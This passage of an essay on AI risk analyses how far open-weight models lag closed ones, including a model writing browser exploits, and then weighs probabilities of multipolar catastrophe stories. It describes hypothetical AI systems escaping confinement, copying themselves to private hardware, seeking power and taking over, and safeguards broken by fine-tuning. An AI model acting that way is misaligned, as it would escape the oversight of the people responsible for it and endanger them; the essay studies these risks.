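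Derivatives are somewhat less concentrated. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, which was gaining about 200 a day, and 82,506 of Google's models. The same report implies about 58,000 for Meta. Of the three developers' combined total, Qwen has 52%, Google 28% and Meta 20%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6 developers. Including DeepSeek, Moonshot and others would raise this figure, but it would still be far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of derivatives. The third-largest source of derivatives, an account called Unsloth, mostly repackages other people's models to make them easier to run.

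A frontier model with a new name can also be built from an older one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added, so a flaw from K3's first stage of training could well be in both models.

This concentration matters for accidents because one hidden flaw in a Qwen model could affect thousands of owners. For deliberate misuse, the number of owners is what matters, since one person might use a model to guard a network while another uses an identical copy to break into it.

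### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI found that, on its general index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from an average of about three months in October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability in October 2026. The top open model in cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

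Despite these figures, open models may not be further behind in hacking than in general. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The results depend on the tests and on which model is newest, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than about four to seven months.

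The gap changes quickly in the newest figures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index to calculate that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3, the best open model was 93 days behind, only because nobody had released a better one. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

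If only one developer released open models, and its models were always equally far behind on the day of release, then

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

A developer that was two months behind at release and published a new model every six months would be five months behind on average.

All these comparisons leave out models that developers have built but not released, so the best private systems may be ahead of open models by more than the measured gap.

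### Can stronger systems defend against weaker ones?

Some people find it reassuring that open models lag behind the best closed ones, because anyone who attacks with an open model will face defenders with a better one. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models.

This argument works well when the outcome depends on who is stronger. An open-weight agent that tried to take over a bank would have to get past security built with better AI. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected real one should be harder to attack.

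Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. In one report that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the model used the published fixes to attack people who still had the old version. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Faster updates could protect these people. A stronger AI might have found the original flaws sooner, but it couldn't protect someone whose browser hadn't updated.

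In a more extreme case, such as a biological weapon, the lag would delay the harm without preventing it. Suppose closed models became able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus in January. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would be able to do the same between May and August. Closed models would be better still by then, but that would help only if people had used the time to prepare, for example by producing vaccines.

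Weaker models can also partly make up for their disadvantage by being cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. This is a serious advantage when there are thousands of badly protected companies to attack and breaking into any of them is enough, but it is much less useful if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

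Attackers are already using open-source agents, even though open models have not caught up with the leading closed ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, researchers found that someone had used such agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

### Will developers keep releasing weights?

Giving away an expensive model makes the most sense for a company that earns its money some other way. Alibaba and Amazon both rent out computing power, so a popular free model can bring them customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists cloud computing and advertising among the ways Chinese developers profit indirectly from their models. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with few paying customers abroad loses little by giving its model away there, and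 may gain a reputation and a large community of users.

These incentives could weaken as the models become more valuable. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as closed, along with Meta's Muse Spark, launched in April. Moonshot and Z.ai showed signs of caution but still published their weights. Moonshot first sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days, and Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, while the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

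The government has more support for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports the claim without confirming it, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. A successful crackdown would leave open developers much further behind if they have kept up mainly by distillation, but would change little if distillation is only a small part of their success. Heavy reliance on distillation would also mean that open and closed models have been less independent than they looked, since a model trained on a rival's outputs can pick up its mistakes.

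A shortage of chips may be a bigger threat. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In November, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to Nvidia's chips. The report relied on unnamed sources. By the formula above, releasing every twelve months instead of every six would raise the average lag from five months to eight. With less compute, Moonshot's models might also be further behind on the day of release.

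The effect on open models as a whole would probably be smaller, because DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Amazon could fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases. Chinese developers are also becoming less dependent on American chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that Huawei's chips can run the model, although running a model takes far less compute than training one.

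Even if every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, people would still have K3.1 Pro. It would fall further behind newer models each month, and so pose less of a threat to anyone with up-to-date defences. But if it can already do something terrible that needs only a fixed level of ability, it will still be able to do it in ten years, probably on much cheaper hardware.

### Which stories need open release?

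The Flash Economy depends on open-weight models more than the other stories do. If CoinMart had only sold access to its bargaining software, it could have shut down every DAO that used the software. However, the story works only if the free software is the best in the world, or at least good enough that nobody can resist it. Today's free models are weaker than the best proprietary ones. A DAO built on one would face banks and governments whose AI was several months ahead, which is a long time in a story that takes little more than a year. The story would be more plausible if a leading developer released the weights of its best model.

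The Production Web could happen without open-weight models, but they would make it harder to stop. If the leading developers refused to sell software that replaces managers, a firm could use an open model a few months behind theirs. A large company could easily afford to run a few hundred copies if they replaced most of its managers.

Open release could make the automation cascade better or worse. If power companies and hospitals all ran private versions of the same base model, its developer couldn't correct a flaw in all of them at once. An influence-seeking system that had copied itself to private hardware would also be hard to find. But private copies would keep working if a large host or developer failed, so the failure would affect fewer people.

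The measured-goals story, the captured-sensors story and gradual disempowerment would happen in much the same way if every model were closed. Cheap open models could speed them up by lowering the cost of automation. They could also protect people a little. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, credits open weights with preventing the concentration of power. This protection is weak for people who have the weights but no chips, because they still depend on someone else to run the model.

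One of CFG's own scenarios, "Decentralised mayhem", does depend on open release. An American company publishes a model that is four months behind the leader, with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. By the end of 2027, outsiders have broken the safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Governments eventually ban the publication of very large models, but they can't recall the ones already released. By mid-2029, people live with constant, enormously damaging attacks and pay closed developers to protect them, but nobody has lost control of the world.

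## How do the probabilities of the stories depend on these assumptions?

Every multipolar story is a conjunction, which means that several things must all happen for it to come true. Its probability is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second step if the first has happened, and so on. For a story with three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

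The table applies this to a simplified Production Web with five steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Probability on its own | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays divided | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI-run firms dominate production | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| The firms stop serving people | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Nobody stops them | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The loss is permanent | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All five | 3% | 10% |

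The middle column treats the steps as independent, and the last column accounts for earlier steps making later ones more likely. For example, if AI-run firms have already taken over production and stopped serving people, governments have probably been slow to act, and they may well be slow again. No step's probability rises by more than 0.2, but the overall probability triples.

Steps are often correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will be unable to understand what their AI systems are doing. If they can't, the last three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If they can, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, as in the middle column, but the chance that all three steps happen is 18%, compared with 9% if they were independent.

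### Which step matters most?

The next table starts from the 10% estimate and changes one step at a time by 0.2.

| Step, with its starting value | Total if the step is 0.2 lower | Total if it is 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays divided (0.6) | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| AI-run firms dominate production (0.75) | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| The firms stop serving people (0.4) | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| Nobody stops them (0.7) | 7.2% | 13.0% |
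| The loss is permanent (0.8) | 7.6% | 12.6% |

Changing a step's probability by 0.2 affects the total most at the third step, because that step has the lowest probability. People also disagree about this step by more than 0.2 in either direction. Someone who agrees with Christiano that firms would abandon their owners only if their AI were badly misaligned, and who expects alignment to go well, might put it at 0.05. Someone who expects competition to erode human control whether or not alignment goes well might put it at 0.8. With the other steps unchanged, the total would be 1.3% for the first person and 20% for the second.

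This step depends on alignment as well as competition, so knowing exactly how many developers and data-centre owners there will be wouldn't be enough to determine its probability. But those numbers strongly affect whether power stays divided and whether anyone can stop the firms. If both of those steps were certain, the total probability would be 24%, and if each were half as likely as in the example, it would be 2.5%.

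### Why vivid stories seem too likely

A conjunction of claims can never be more likely than any one of them, but people often judge that it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. *Burdensome Details*, by the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky, describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. Cutting support sounded like Reagan, so adding it made the whole prediction sound more like him. Training may not help much, since *Missing Chapters* reports that Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among Stanford doctoral students who had taken several courses in probability and statistics.

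The Flash Economy has many such details, including free yachts, a deal to abolish nuclear weapons and a division of the planet into cones. If a story has ten of them, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the full version is about 35% as likely as the same story without them. A reader who finds the full version more convincing is making the same mistake as the people in the experiment.

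However, details can also be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone who doubts that software could ever control a construction company might read a story in which a rich DAO buys shares in one. They may reasonably decide that the general claim is more likely than they thought, as long as they rate the detailed story as less likely than the general claim.

### Why long lists of steps seem too unlikely

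The opposite mistake is to split an event into many steps and give each too low a probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2%.

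Trump's win doesn't prove Silver was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The better evidence comes from the middle of the campaign. When Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and Silver's later estimates didn't seem to account for that.

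Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't adjust their probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

In the five-step example, someone could split "nobody stops them", which has a probability of 0.7, into three steps: shareholders don't, governments don't, and the owners of data centres don't. Giving each step a moderate-sounding 0.7 produces a combined probability of 0.34, about half the original figure. To keep the combined probability at 0.7, each step would need about 0.89. That is quite reasonable for the second and third steps, because if shareholders have failed to act, the others may have failed for the same reasons.

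Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. A commenter who had competed in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that its best forecasters used the method all the time. The method is sound, since the formula for a conjunction is a theorem, but choosing the numbers is difficult. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find a long list of steps more persuasive.

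### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would help them. His argument has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070. Several reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same steps, and the table includes those of the researcher Ben Garfinkel and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that a gradual takeoff could still have one winner.

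| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 77% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| Some seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 30% | 95% |
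| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 44% |

The three agree fairly well about incentives. They disagree most about whether alignment is hard and whether people could recover from a very damaging failure. Neither question is purely structural, but Carlsmith's reasons for the second half of his list include the number of developers. He expects some to be careless and others to take risks for fear of falling behind.

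Carlsmith warns against relying on his exact figure. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also considers 5% a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress since then has made the first step look much more likely. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would give 7.9%.

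The probabilities Kokotajlo gave for his steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance of catastrophe at 65%. The two figures are consistent if he thought catastrophe could also happen in other ways, or if he didn't trust the multiplication.

Nate Soares, another reviewer and an AI safety researcher, made the second complaint directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three steps in a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worried that the number of steps had largely determined the answer. His own figures for the shorter version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. He then tried all six steps and got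 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

Soares also argued that survival can be the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. For instance, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of survival. Cautious estimates for each condition would make survival look unlikely here, just as they make catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's list.

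Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctions, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, and that for these you should multiply the probabilities. When steps share a cause, he would rather make that cause a separate step, so that people can argue about it openly. He also doubted that all his steps were closely linked, because the difficulty of alignment is not obviously connected to how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds.

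Soares shows that the form of an argument can raise or lower the probability it produces, but not which probability is right. Carlsmith's shorter version also gave about 5%, although he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. A useful check is to list what catastrophe and survival would each require, then estimate the probability of each. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, at least one of the lists needs work.

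Carlsmith's estimate covers only some of the multipolar stories, however accurate it is. It counts a takeover by one system or by many, so it includes the automation cascade and the captured-sensors story. It leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned AI seeking power, which excludes gradual disempowerment by obedient systems and probably much of the measured-goals story. The Production Web belongs in the estimate only if the firms' AI seeks power for itself, which is part of what Critch and Christiano disagreed about.

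The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also treat catastrophe as a conjunction, although they do so to challenge optimists. They list four ways that humanity could survive for thousands of years:

- Scientific obstacles prevent extremely powerful AI.
- People ban it.
- Its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

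Catastrophe requires all four ways of surviving to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because each way faces serious difficulties and someone would have to be very confident that several would work to get a much lower number.

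They also mention a multipolar way to survive, in which several misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they are in a stable conflict with one another. They doubt that such a balance would last thousands of years. Their definition of catastrophe includes people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world where AI has political control and leaves people free in their private lives. A mild version of the measured-goals story might therefore count as survival.

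### Many routes to the same end

Defenders of these stories often reply that catastrophe is a disjunction, so only one of several routes has to happen. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 49%

If the routes share a cause, the chance that at least one happens is lower. In the common-cause model used earlier for misaligned systems, it is 34% if a common cause decides all three routes half the time, and 20% if it always does. If at most one route can happen, the chance is the sum of their probabilities, 60%.

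Critch's versions of the Production Web start differently but then need almost all the same things to go wrong, so they are not separate routes in this sense. Treating them as independent would count those later steps twice. The variants do support a higher probability for a single step. Suppose firms could automate by starting with managers or with engineers, and each way had an independent 50% chance. The chance that they automate somehow would be 75%, the figure for the second step in the five-step example. A good estimate therefore often needs to combine the alternative ways each step could happen before multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

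Sotala (2018), another AI safety researcher, makes the disjunctive argument more fully in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He thought people had focused too much on one story, in which a single superintelligent system escapes and takes over. Critics could then fairly object that such a specific story was unlikely. He breaks the story into parts and lists alternatives for each. An AI system might escape, or its owners might release it to make money, to commit a crime or because they trust it. It might also stay officially confined while a company follows all its advice, because nobody wants to risk their job by disagreeing. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at hacking, biological weapons or manipulating people.

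Some of Sotala's alternatives depend on the number of AI systems. A single system that could eventually take over has good reason to wait until it is ready. One of several systems might attack early, even with a poor chance of success, because it fears that another will move first. In one of his scenarios, many such attempts do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This suggests that more systems could raise the chance of a disaster that kills millions while lowering the chance that any one attempt ends human control for good. But he notes that one disaster could make society less able to prevent the next.

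One route can also lead to another. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI system that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more powerful at once. A multipolar story would then be the first part of a unipolar one, and adding their probabilities would count some worlds twice.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every way that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, based on who intends the killing: nobody, states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. In its example of the first category, robots gain legal rights, earn their own wages and become the majority of consumers and voters. They replace farmland with solar panels because solar panels are more profitable, and most people starve. This story resembles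 the Production Web, except that the robots legally own things and can outvote people who object.

Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must avoid all five categories to survive. This is true by definition, since the categories cover every case, so it doesn't show how likely any of them is. The standard is still demanding. If the five were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 1% to keep the chance of any occurring below 5%.

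Long lists of routes can mislead people just as long lists of steps can. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route, and so gives 5% to each of ten independent routes, will get a 40% chance that at least one happens, even if most of them deserve far less. A similar remedy is to ask, before counting a new route, whether it could still happen if all the others had failed.

### Expert estimates by story

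In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which routes to an existential catastrophe from AI were most likely, and 75 replied. The results, published in 2021, are estimates of how likely each route is to be the cause, assuming that such a catastrophe has happened.

| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| Measured goals | 18% |
| Automation cascade | 16% |
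| A single superintelligence | 16% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. If a researcher put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, an 18% share would mean a 1.8% chance of the measured-goals story.

Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. At least one person gave each scenario a share of 70% or more, while most respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the older picture of AI risk, a single superintelligence, since they entered the field. Some may have done so only because they now expected something else to go wrong first.

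The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers answered it before Critch published the Production Web and the Flash Economy, and more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Few newer estimates separate the stories. AI Impacts lists destructive competition as a separate argument for risk, but its large survey of machine-learning researchers gives only a total probability of human extinction, with a median of 5% to 10%. Critch's 2021 estimates separate a gradual loss of control from a takeover by a single power, but they are one person's view, and he wrote some of the stories himself.

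### How evidence moves probability between stories

Evidence about structural assumptions can change which catastrophe is most likely without much changing the total chance of catastrophe. The next table also uses invented numbers, with an equal chance that advanced AI systems will be very similar or very different. Each figure is the chance that a story is the first to end human control, so the figures in a column can be added to get the total chance.

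| Story | If systems are similar | If systems are different | Estimate before finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a single system | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Automation cascade and joint takeover | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Production Web | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 17% | 15% | 16% |

Similarity makes a joint takeover more likely and a takeover by one bad exception less likely. The table is also based on the assumption that similarity would help the firms in the Production Web agree to protect people. Evidence of similarity would therefore raise the probability of the cascade and lower that of the Production Web, but it would hardly change the total.

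The last column must be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each case is. So if learning that the systems are similar would raise someone's estimate of the probability of a cascade, learning that they are different must lower it. Someone who would raise their estimate after either result should already have a higher one.

Concentration of power works in a similar way. In the five-step example, the probability that power stays divided is 60%. Suppose new evidence shows one developer pulling ahead, and this probability falls to 30%. The chance of the Production Web then halves, from about 10% to 5%. But the chance of a world dominated by one developer or system, which has its own dangers, rises from 40% to 70%.

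Whether the total chance of catastrophe rises or falls depends on which of the two worlds is more dangerous. If power stays divided, the remaining four steps give a 17% chance of catastrophe (0.75 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the chance is 10% in a world with one dominant power, the evidence lowers the total from 14% to 12%, and if it is 25%, the evidence raises the total from 20% to 23%. These figures leave out every other multipolar story. Including those stories would make the divided world more dangerous, but the comparison would work in the same way.

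To lower the total probability more reliably, people would have to change a step that many stories share. For example, the loss of control has to be permanent in all of them. Keeping the ability to live without AI would therefore make recovery more likely after a cascade or a Production Web, whether the systems were similar or different. It would help less against a single system strong enough to defeat everyone at once.
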